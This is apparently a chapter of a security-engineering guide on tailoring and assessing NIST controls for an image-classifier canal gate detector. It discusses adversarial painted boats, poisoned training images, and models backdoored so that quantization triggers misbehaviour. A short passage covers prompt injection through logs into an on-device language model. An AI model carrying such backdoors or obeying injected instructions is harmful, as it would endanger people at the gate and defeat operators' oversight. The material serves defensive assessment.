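| Component | Operators' console. The detector has no display. |
| Status | Implemented, except for the stop command, which is compensated |
| Value | The console locks after 15 minutes without input and stays locked until an operator logs in |
| Why not in full | A ten-second login would let a closing gate travel another 50 cm |
| Replacement | PE-3(1): a stop button that needs no login, in a room with a card lock |
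| Why it is comparable | The door keeps strangers away from the button, and the button can only stop the gate |
| Evidence | With the console locked, the button stopped the gate. A card without permission did not open the door. |
| Remaining risk | Anyone in the room can stop the gate, possibly in the wrong position during a flood. The log cannot identify the person. |
| Decision | Name of the authorizing official, date and period of acceptance |
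| Reopen if | The agency moves the console, shares the room or gives the button another function |

In a nearly identical example, NIST suggests extra physical security in place of a device lock for some real-time applications. AC-11(1), which hides what was on the screen when the console locks, is a separate baseline entry and needs its own decision.

The AU-4 entry needs no replacement, but an assessor has to be able to check its number:

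| Field | Invented entry for AU-4, audit log storage capacity |
|---|---|
| Component | Detector |
| Status | Implemented |
| Value | Storage for 30 days of records at 200 a day |
| Implementation | 380 KB of flash, with one 4 KB block kept free for erasing. The rest holds 6,016 records of 64 bytes. |
| Related controls | AU-4(1): transfer daily, and immediately for security events. AU-5: alert headquarters within an hour of a logging failure. AU-11: long-term copies at headquarters. |
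| Evidence | Engineers filled the log and confirmed that the device overwrote the oldest transferred record first |
| Remaining risk | After 30 days without radio contact, or sooner if an attacker creates events, the device overwrites records that exist nowhere else |
| Decision | Name of the authorizing official and date |
| Reopen if | The device averages more than 200 records a day, or the model or a record grows |

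The flash is full and holds two copies of the model, so making the model 50 KB larger would shrink the log by 100 KB and cut its capacity from 30 days to 22.

The third entry is for a control that the agency added itself:

| Field | Invented entry for PE-3(5), tamper protection |
|---|---|
| Component | Circuit board, including the processor and secure element |
| Status | Added; in no security baseline |
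| Threat | A thief opens the cabinet and copies the model (AML.T0044) or the keys |
| Value | Detect tampering, using a wire mesh and a light sensor in a sealed inner box |
| Implementation | If the mesh breaks or light enters, a circuit wipes the model key and clears its working copies. The device stops the gate, sends an alarm and wipes the radio key. |
| Also supports | CM-8(3), as its replacement |
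| Evidence | Engineers opened a sample box. The alarm arrived and they could not read the model. |
| Upkeep | Technicians replace the backup cell on schedule |
| Remaining risk | An attacker can measure power draw from outside the box. A vandal can force the gate into manual control, and new keys take at least 90 minutes to arrive. |
| Decision | Name of the authorizing official, date and period of acceptance |
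| Reopen if | The board changes, or somebody publishes a way past the mesh |

### Memory, processor load and power

The control set fits on the device, but the log and the storage slots take all 4,096 KB of flash. Each 16 KB manifest has to hold two signatures, two hashes and the separate hashes for parts of the model. These take 13,763 bytes, which leaves about 2.6 KB free.

RAM is less of a problem. The encrypted link, the log and the last 30 seconds of results need a little over 6 KB while the model runs. If the model, images and firmware use 900 KB, nearly 118 KB remains.

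The response-time calculation did not include the image checks under SI-10. If they take 1 ms per image, inference time rises from 40 to 41 ms and processor load from 66% to 67%. The longest response time for inference becomes 58 ms, within its 100 ms deadline. Daily logs, status messages and authentication codes together use about three minutes of radio time a day.

The light beam makes power a bigger concern. A beam that draws half a watt would use 12 Wh a day if it stayed on, six times as much as the processor. The agency should switch it on only while the gate moves. With 20 one-minute movements a day, the beam would then use less than 0.2 Wh.

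### Controls that fail together

Several rows depend on the same key, computer or box, and NIST notes that the failure of one control may explain the failure of others.

| Shared item | Controls that depend on it | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's signing key | CM-14 (in place of SI-3), SI-7(1) | Keep the expected hashes for IA-3(4) on a computer that cannot sign |
| Secure element | SC-8(1), SC-28(1), SC-28(3), IA-3(4) | Give every detector its own keys |
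| Gateway | SC-7(17) (in place of SI-2), AU-11, IA-3(4) | Store logs and compare hashes on other headquarters computers |
| Sealed box | PE-3(5), CM-8(3) | Keep the door alarm on a separate circuit |
| Detector's firmware | AC-7, SC-4, SI-7(1), SI-10, SI-15 | Connect the light beam directly to the motor's relay |

The signing key is the most serious of these because it affects every gate. Someone who stole it could sign a false model that would pass both CM-14 and SI-7(1). Attestation could still reveal the change, but only if the thief cannot alter the list of hashes that headquarters expects.

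If the processor reads the light beam, an attacker who controls the firmware can make the processor ignore both sensors. A beam that cuts the motor's power through a relay would still work during such an attack. However, a dirty lens could then keep the gate from moving, so the agency would need a manual override for floods.

### Attack paths with few controls left

The agency also has to follow each attack from start to finish and count the controls that would still work:

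| Attack | Controls that would not stop it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| A painted boat | SI-7(1), SI-10 and usually SI-15 | SI-22 |
| Code injected into RAM through a firmware flaw | CM-14, SI-7(1), IA-3(4), and SI-2 while a patch waits | SC-8(1) and SI-16 |
| Poisoned training images | CM-14, SI-7(1), IA-3(4) | SI-22 and the training system's own controls |
| Power connected directly to the motor | All 22 | The door alarm and the mechanical clutch |

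The injected code is the worst result because two separate tailoring decisions weakened the defenses against it. The replacement for SI-3 does not cover such code, and the wet-season exception to SI-2 can leave the flaw unpatched for 60 days. An official who approved the two entries on different pages could easily miss their combined effect.

SC-8(1) helps against an attacker on the radio if the firmware verifies each message's authentication code before it interprets anything else in the message. SI-16 (memory protection) is in the moderate baseline and requires protection against unauthorized code execution. Many microcontrollers have hardware that can prevent code from running in RAM, so the agency should require its use here rather than scope SI-16 out as a control for larger computers. The agency could also add SI-14 (non-persistence), which is in no security baseline, and restart the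 detector every night while the gate is at rest. That would remove injected code, although the attacker could inject it again.

The painted boat case depends entirely on the light beam, which an attacker could try to defeat by shining a lamp into the receiver. Before each closing, the device should briefly switch the beam off and confirm that the receiver reports an obstruction. This would catch a stuck receiver or a lamp that was already on, but not a lamp switched on after the test.

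The authorizing official has to accept the risk that somebody powers the motor directly. The plan should list the clutch as a safety feature that the agency must maintain.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows how the original set would change in three situations. A dash means no change, and the table omits rows that stay the same in all three.

| Control | High-impact rating | Linux board with a language model | Locked indoor site |
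|---|---|---|---|
| SC-21 | – | Check whether the new software looks up names | – |
| AC-11 | Find another replacement | – | – |
| CM-8(3) | – | Detect new USB devices automatically; keep the box for the rest | Use seals and guards |
| SI-2 | – | Deliver language-model updates by hand | – |
| SI-3 | – | Run a scanner and keep CM-14 as an addition | – |
| AU-4 | Add AU-5(1) and AU-5(2) | Log every result for about 36 days in 2 GB | – |
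| SI-7(1) | Add SI-7(2), SI-7(5) and SI-7(15) | Check the language model too | – |
| SI-10 | – | Check text as well as images | – |
| SI-15 | – | Limit what the model's text can trigger | – |
| PE-3(5) | – | – | Use seals without key erasure |
| SR-9 | Now a baseline control | – | Keep for deliveries and repairs |

If an inspection found that the clutch had rusted solid and the gate could crush somebody, the system would be rated high-impact. The high baseline already requires PE-3(1), so the locked control room would no longer count as a replacement for AC-11. The agency could add PE-6(3), video surveillance, which isn't in any security baseline and would also show who pressed the stop button.

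Some of the 83 extra entries conflict with earlier choices. AU-10 (non-repudiation) requires proof of who performed each action on a list the agency sets, so the agency would have to leave the stop command off it. SC-3 requires the system to isolate its security functions from its other functions, which may mean buying a different processor.

**A larger processor with a language model.** Suppose the agency installs a Linux board with 8 GB of storage and 4 GB of RAM. The image classifier still controls the gate, but the board also runs a 1 GB language model that answers technicians' questions about the logs. The radio is no faster, so sending a new language model would take about 93 days. The board also needs a much larger solar supply.

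Prompt injection through the logs is now relevant. Kressel and colleagues list prompt injection under four ATLAS tactics, from initial access to defence evasion. Checking the text under SI-10 will miss some injected instructions because they can look like ordinary sentences. It is safer to use AC-6 (least privilege), which is already in the baseline, to deny the language model permission to move the gate or change its settings.

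**A locked indoor site.** Suppose the original detector stands in a guarded pump house, and its camera films the canal through a window. The detector can inherit much of PE-3 and PE-6 from the building. Numbered seals could replace the mesh and key erasure, and this change would also end the risk of a broken box disabling the gate for 90 minutes. The agency cannot simply delete PE-3(5), though, because it serves as the replacement for CM-8(3).

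Encrypted storage and individual keys should stay, since detectors still leave the building for repair and a guard can be bribed. The rows for SI-10, SI-15 and SI-22 do not change, because the camera still films public water and anyone can bring a painted boat past the window.

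## Assessing the tailored set and keeping it valid after deployment

In the Assess step of the Risk Management Framework, assessors check whether the claims in the canal gate's security plan are true. They use the procedures in SP 800-53A, a companion to the control catalogue. NIST (2022) published the fifth revision of SP 800-53A in January 2022.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

Under SP 800-53A, assessors can examine documents, equipment or activities; interview the people responsible; or test something by running it under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. Each assessment procedure splits a control into determination statements, single claims that an assessor can judge. For AU-4 on the gate detector, one statement is that the agency has defined how long the log must last, and another is that the device has enough storage for it.

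| Method | What an assessor might do for AU-4 |
|---|---|
| Examine | Compare the plan's 30 days with the memory map and the size of a record |
| Interview | Ask technicians how they would collect the log if the radio failed |
| Test | Fill the log, write one more record and see which one disappears |

The assessor finds each statement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a related guide for contractors' systems, explains that the second finding can also mean that the assessor did not get enough information. If the chip's maker refused to document its decryption engine, SC-28(1) could receive that finding even though nobody had found a fault.

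Assessors also set the depth and coverage of the work, each at a basic, focused or comprehensive level. Coverage matters for an agency with many similar devices. Suppose 5 of 100 cabinets have a faulty tamper seal. An assessor who inspects ten cabinets at random has a 58% chance of seeing no faulty seal, and would need to inspect 45 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspecting ten may still be enough for something identical in every cabinet, such as the firmware, because headquarters can compare the hashes from all 100.

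### Evidence for absent and replaced controls

An assessor cannot test a control that the agency left out, but can test the reason for leaving it out:

| Entry in the plan | Claim to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SC-21, scoped out | The detector never looks up a network name | No lookup code in the compiled firmware, and no lookups in a day of recorded traffic |
| SI-3, compensated by CM-14 | A scanner does not fit, and the device rejects unsigned files | The memory map, and attempts to install altered files |
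| CM-8(3), compensated by PE-3(5) | Nobody can attach a board without opening the box | An attempt to do so on a sample unit |
| PS-3, inherited | The personnel office has screened every canal technician | The office's list, compared with the list of people who hold cabinet keys |

A compensated control needs evidence both that the original control did not fit and that the replacement works, since a replacement can work even where the original would have fitted. For an inherited control, the assessor does not repeat the provider's assessment, but *800-53a*, an unofficial condensed version of the guide, notes that the assessor does verify that the system uses the control. This check would identify a contractor who never went through the canal agency's personnel office.

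### SAFE-AI's interview questions

The SP 800-53A procedures were not written with trained models in mind. SAFE-AI, whose threat tables the agency used earlier, adds interview questions for its 100 controls, with model answers that contain blanks to fill in. Kressel and colleagues sort the questions by the framework's four system elements. Two of those for the AI Model element suit the gate detector:

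| | SI-7, integrity | SI-3, malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Question, in short | Which tools check the model for unauthorized changes, and what happens when they find one? | How does the agency look for backdoors introduced during transfer learning? |
| An answer that sounds complete | "The device hashes the model." | "The device accepts only signed models." |
| What the assessor should ask for next | A test in which somebody changes one byte of the model in flash on a spare unit | The public model's origin, and tests of the finished model for hidden triggers |

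The agency made its model by transfer learning, which means retraining a ready-made model for a new task. The SI-3 question is useful because a signature under CM-14 cannot rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the agency signed it.

In the SI-7 test, the detector should find the changed byte while the gate is moving, within the roughly 19 seconds it takes to make one full pass over the model. The assessor should also check that the gate then stops and the alarm arrives.

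Some of the questions leave gaps in the controls they address. Those for AC-7 (unsuccessful logon attempts) are about simultaneous sessions, inactive users and deepfakes, but not how many wrong codes a user may enter. The question for CM-14 is about how staff install patches and does not mention signatures. CM-3 and SI-2 have no question about the model, although one under CM-5 deals with changes to the systems that hold it. Assessors should use the sets to supplement the SP 800-53A procedures. The sets cover only interviews, so the examinations and tests have to come from elsewhere.

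### Testing the compressed model on the device

Engineers usually quantize a model after training it, so the detector does not run the exact model they trained. Rounding can push a boat's score from just above the detection threshold to just below it, and the average accuracy may not show this. If the quantized model misses 20 boats that the original found but finds 20 others that the original missed, the two models have the same accuracy on the test set.

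Quantization can also make a model more or less vulnerable to attack, depending on how engineers do it. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that ordinary quantization made image classifiers more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The network's layers amplify small disturbances, and rounding can enlarge them further. The paper's method limits this amplification and produced quantized models that were more robust than the full-precision ones.

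A poorly designed test can make a quantized model look safer than it is. Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre (2019) studied quantized networks for embedded systems and found that quantization disrupted the gradients that many attacks follow but gave no robust protection. Attacks also transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized versions. If the agency designed its test patterns on the 32-bit model, many might fail on the detector for that reason alone, whereas an attacker with a stolen copy would design them for the 8-bit model.

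Quantization can activate an attack hidden in a model. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once quantized. The agency could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and then trigger the misbehavior by quantizing it.

All three studies used standard image collections, so their results do not predict a failure rate at the canal, but they are a good reason to test the exact file the device will run. Before testing, the assessor should confirm that the file's hash matches the one in the signed manifest.

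The number of test images depends on the detection rate the agency set under SA-15(1). If the model detects the boat in all 300 independent attacked images, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. A spare detector can process 300 images in 30 seconds. But consecutive pictures of one boat are not independent, so the agency needs images with different boats, patterns, distances and light.

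### Timing tests under attack

The response-time calculation covered the detector's own tasks. An attacker can add work that is not on that list. Suppose the service port receives up to 11,520 bytes a second, a common speed, and each byte interrupts the processor for 20 microseconds. Somebody who floods the port then takes up 23% of the processor's time:

| Task | Deadline | Longest response, normal | Longest response, port flooded |
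|---|---|---|---|
| Gate control | 10 ms | 7 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Inference | 100 ms | 58 ms | 83 ms |

Both tasks still meet their deadlines, but gate control has less than 1 ms to spare. At twice the port speed, gate control would need about 13 ms and miss its deadline. The agency should lock the port's speed and turn the port off while the gate moves, unless a technician has logged in.

Engineers can check the figures by making the firmware switch a pin on the chip when each task becomes ready and when it finishes, and recording the pin with a separate instrument. The detector's own clock is unreliable for this because it may lose ticks under the same load. The test should combine the worst conditions: a flooded port, junk radio traffic, wrong login codes, a log transfer and images that take longest to process. If any response takes longer than the calculated limit, the calculation left something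 out. It is reassuring if none does, though the test may have missed the worst case.

### Physical tests on sample units

Some tests damage the device, so the agency needs spares. Opening the sealed box, for example, destroys the keys. If five boxes all erase their keys correctly, the agency can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of boxes would. Buying and breaking hundreds of boxes to raise that figure would be impractical, so the assessor should also examine the circuit design for faults that would affect every unit. At least one sample should have spent a winter outdoors, since cold and vibration may affect the mesh and the backup cell.

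A penetration test measures how much effort an attack takes. The testers imitate one class of attacker, with the documents that such an attacker would probably have and a fixed amount of time. The canal calls for two tests:

- **At the cabinet.** The team has 90 minutes, the time a technician needs to arrive.
- **In a laboratory.** The team has two weeks with a detector that it has taken away.

In both, the team succeeds if it obtains anything that works at another gate. Moving this one gate by powering its motor directly would show nothing new, because the authorizing official has already accepted that risk.

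The agency should also test a painted boat at a real gate, with the motor disconnected, in daylight and at dusk, because a test with image files leaves out the lens, the weather and the light beam.

### From a finding to a decision

In a hypothetical assessment, the firmware's source code checks each model's signature twice, so that an attacker who makes the processor skip one check still fails. The compiler, however, removed the second check because it looked redundant. After three hours in the laboratory, testers installed a false model by briefly disturbing the power supply once. An assessor who examined only the source code would have been satisfied.

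The assessment report records CM-14 as "other than satisfied", with the part that failed and what an attacker could do with it. The agency may fix a weakness before the report is final, in which case the assessor has to reassess the changed control. This fix will take longer, so the agency enters it in the plan of action and milestones:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | One power disturbance lets an attacker install an unsigned model |
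| Controls | CM-14, SI-7(1) |
| Causes | The compiler removed a check, and the chip cannot detect short voltage drops |
| Until fixed | Headquarters sends a technician after any unexpected attestation result |
| Within 30 days | Engineers restore the second check and confirm that it is in the compiled program |
| Within 45 days | Testers repeat the attack on a new sample |
| Within 120 days | Every gate runs the corrected firmware |
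| What remains | A more precise attacker could disturb both checks |

Only the first cause has a remedy and a date, because no update can add a voltage sensor to a chip. Leaving the second in the plan with a deadline that the agency extends every year would suggest that a repair was coming. It is better to split the entry. The agency can close the software weakness when the last gate has the new firmware. The authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk from the hardware weakness or end it by replacing the detectors.

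The authorizing official, not the assessor, makes that decision. The official could authorize the system on condition that the agency meets the 120-day deadline, and accept the hardware weakness for one year at a time. Accepting it is reasonable because attestation would probably reveal a false model after the restart, and each detector has its own keys. The official should also require voltage detection in the next purchase. If the gate's rating rose to high, or somebody published an easier version of the attack, the agency would have to ask the official again.

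### Treating a new model as a configuration change

A retrained model arrives as data, and an engineer might therefore send it out with less review than new firmware. At the canal it can change the gate's behaviour just as much. In its January 2026 outline, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. Three baseline controls apply:

- **CM-3 (configuration change control)** requires the agency to review, approve and record the change.
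- **CM-4 (impact analyses)** requires it to work out the effects on security before making the change.
- **SI-2 (flaw remediation)** applies when the update corrects a flaw. It requires the agency to test the update for effectiveness and side effects before installing it.

Besides the model file, the record should identify the machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings, which NIST wants the baseline configuration under CM-2 to cover. A new version of the conversion software could round the same weights differently, and nobody could trace the resulting errors if the agency had recorded only the training images.

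After approval, the agency signs the release and sends it out in stages. It could start with a spare detector, continue with ten gates and then update the rest. Running the old and new models together on every image would need about 108% of the processor, so the detector can't compare them side by side while a gate is closing. While the gate is at rest, the detector can run the new model from its spare slot and count the obstructions that model detects.

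The trial has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the old model causes a false stop in 1% of gate movements and the new one in 2%. A gate that moves 20 times a day makes 140 movements a week, so the expected number of false stops is 1.4 with the old model and 2.8 with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten gates over two weeks would produce about 28 with the old model and 56 with the new one.

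The assessor can then concentrate on the controls that the change may have affected:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New last layer, same structure | Detection of ordinary and attacked images, false stops, attestation |
| New model structure | All of these, plus timing, memory and the size of the log |
| New firmware | Nearly every technical control on the device |
| New training images only | Nothing on the device until a new model results, but the checks on the images' source |

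### Rolling back without reopening a flaw

When a new release turns out worse than the old one, going back is easy because the old version is still in the spare slots. But the old version's signature also remains valid, so anyone who can make the detector install an old release can bring back every flaw the agency has fixed since that release.

The usual defence against reinstalling an old, flawed release is a counter in the chip that can only go up. Each signed manifest contains a security version for the firmware and another for the model, and the boot loader refuses any version below the counter's. The agency should raise the counter once the new release has started successfully. Raising it earlier could leave the detector with nothing it is allowed to run if the update fails, while waiting for months would leave time for an attacker to reinstall the old release and exploit its flaw.

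The counter creates a difficulty when one release contains a good fix and a bad model:

| Release | Firmware | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Old, with a known flaw | Old | The gate works well |
| 13 | Corrected | New | The flaw is gone, but false stops increase |
| 14 | Corrected | Old | The flaw is gone and the gate works well |

The agency should sign release 14, which combines the corrected firmware with the old model, rather than return to release 12. Both files are already in the detector's flash, so the radio has to carry only a new 13,763-byte manifest, which takes less than two minutes. This works only if the boot loader can choose the firmware slot and the model slot separately. The detector can then copy the corrected firmware over the flawed version in the other slot, so it has a spare again.

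A model can have security flaws too. If release 13's model was the first to recognize a boat despite a known adversarial pattern painted on it, restoring the earlier model would make that attack work again. The CM-4 impact analysis has to compare that risk with the false stops.

### What Release 5.2.0 added

NIST changed the catalogue itself in August 2025. Release 5.2.0 concentrates on the security and reliability of updates and patches, in response to Executive Order 14306, as NIST explained in its announcement. It has three new entries:

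| New entry | What it covers | Use at the canal |
|---|---|---|
| SI-2(7), root cause analysis | Finding out why an update failed and acting on the cause | Save the step that failed and the battery voltage in one log record |
| SA-15(13), logging syntax | A defined electronic format for security events | Document the 64-byte record so that software at headquarters can read it |
| SA-24, design for cyber resiliency | Designing a system to withstand attacks and recover from them | Test safe mode, the spare slots and the light beam together |

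NIST also revised SI-7(12), on checking the integrity of software before it runs, and updated the discussion of several other controls, including SI-2. The baselines did not change, so an agency that relies only on its baseline will miss the new entries.

SI-2(7) is the most useful of them for devices in the field. If three of the first ten gates reverted to the old release, an office team might just retry the update. But the cause could be a weak battery that interrupts writes to flash, and each retry would drain the battery further.

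For SA-15(13), the agency should keep the compact format on the device and convert the records at headquarters. If a readable text record took 200 bytes, the same flash would hold less than ten days of events instead of 30.

### Monitoring over a slow link

CA-7 (continuous monitoring) requires the agency to decide what to measure and how often. The canal's radio limits most of the evidence to totals and event records:

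| Question | Evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Is the detector running the approved release? | Attestation | After every restart |
| Has the model's behaviour changed? | Hourly counts of detections and unusual scores | Daily |
| Do the camera and the light beam disagree? | An event record and the image | Each time |
| Are tasks finishing on time? | Missed deadlines and the longest response | Daily |
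| Are the seals, lens and clutch in order? | A technician's inspection | Every visit |

Attestation is close to the automated assessment that NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) describes, in which software compares a desired state with the actual one. Attestation shows which model is installed, but the agency needs the detection counts to judge whether that model still suits the canal. At ten images a second, a detection rate of 1% means about 360 detections an hour. If that figure rose tenfold, the cause could be ice, reeds or an attack. Comparing neighbouring gates helps to identify the cause, because ice would probably affect several of them and an attacker may be at only one.

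Kressel and colleagues suggest detecting poisoning by evaluating a model on a human-labelled test set. The full set belongs at headquarters, but the detector could store one test image and check after each restart that the model returns the expected score. The image would use 12 KB of flash and shorten the log by about a day. The check would detect a damaged processor or a faulty conversion, but testing one image gives little information about the model's accuracy.

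### When to tailor again

Many entries in the canal agency's plan have a "Reopen if" field. It has an effect only if somebody is responsible for noticing the event:

| Event | Who would notice | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A new ATLAS release contains a technique that can reach the detector | Security staff, monthly | The controls mapped to the technique, and any the agency removed |
| The agency moves the detector to another gate | Canal managers | The impact rating first, then physical and radio controls |
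| A cryptographic certificate is revoked, or NIST retires an algorithm | Security staff | SC-8(1), SC-28(1) and the signature checks |
| The clutch fails an inspection | Technicians | The impact rating |
| Staff start using the results for another purpose | Canal managers | The impact rating and SI-10 |

Moving the device is the easiest change to overlook because its hash stays the same, attestation succeeds and every technical test still passes. But if the new gate could hold a swimmer under water, the system becomes high-impact. The agency should record each detector's serial number and location in the plan and require approval under CM-3 before anybody moves a detector.

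The authorization process can change as well. DoD wrote its July 2025 AI guide for the Risk Management Framework, but in September 2025 it announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and puts more weight on automation and continuous monitoring. If the Army Corps of Engineers runs the canal gate, it should ask its authorizing official which process applies before planning the next assessment. Hashes, timing records and test results from the deployed device would be useful evidence under either process.
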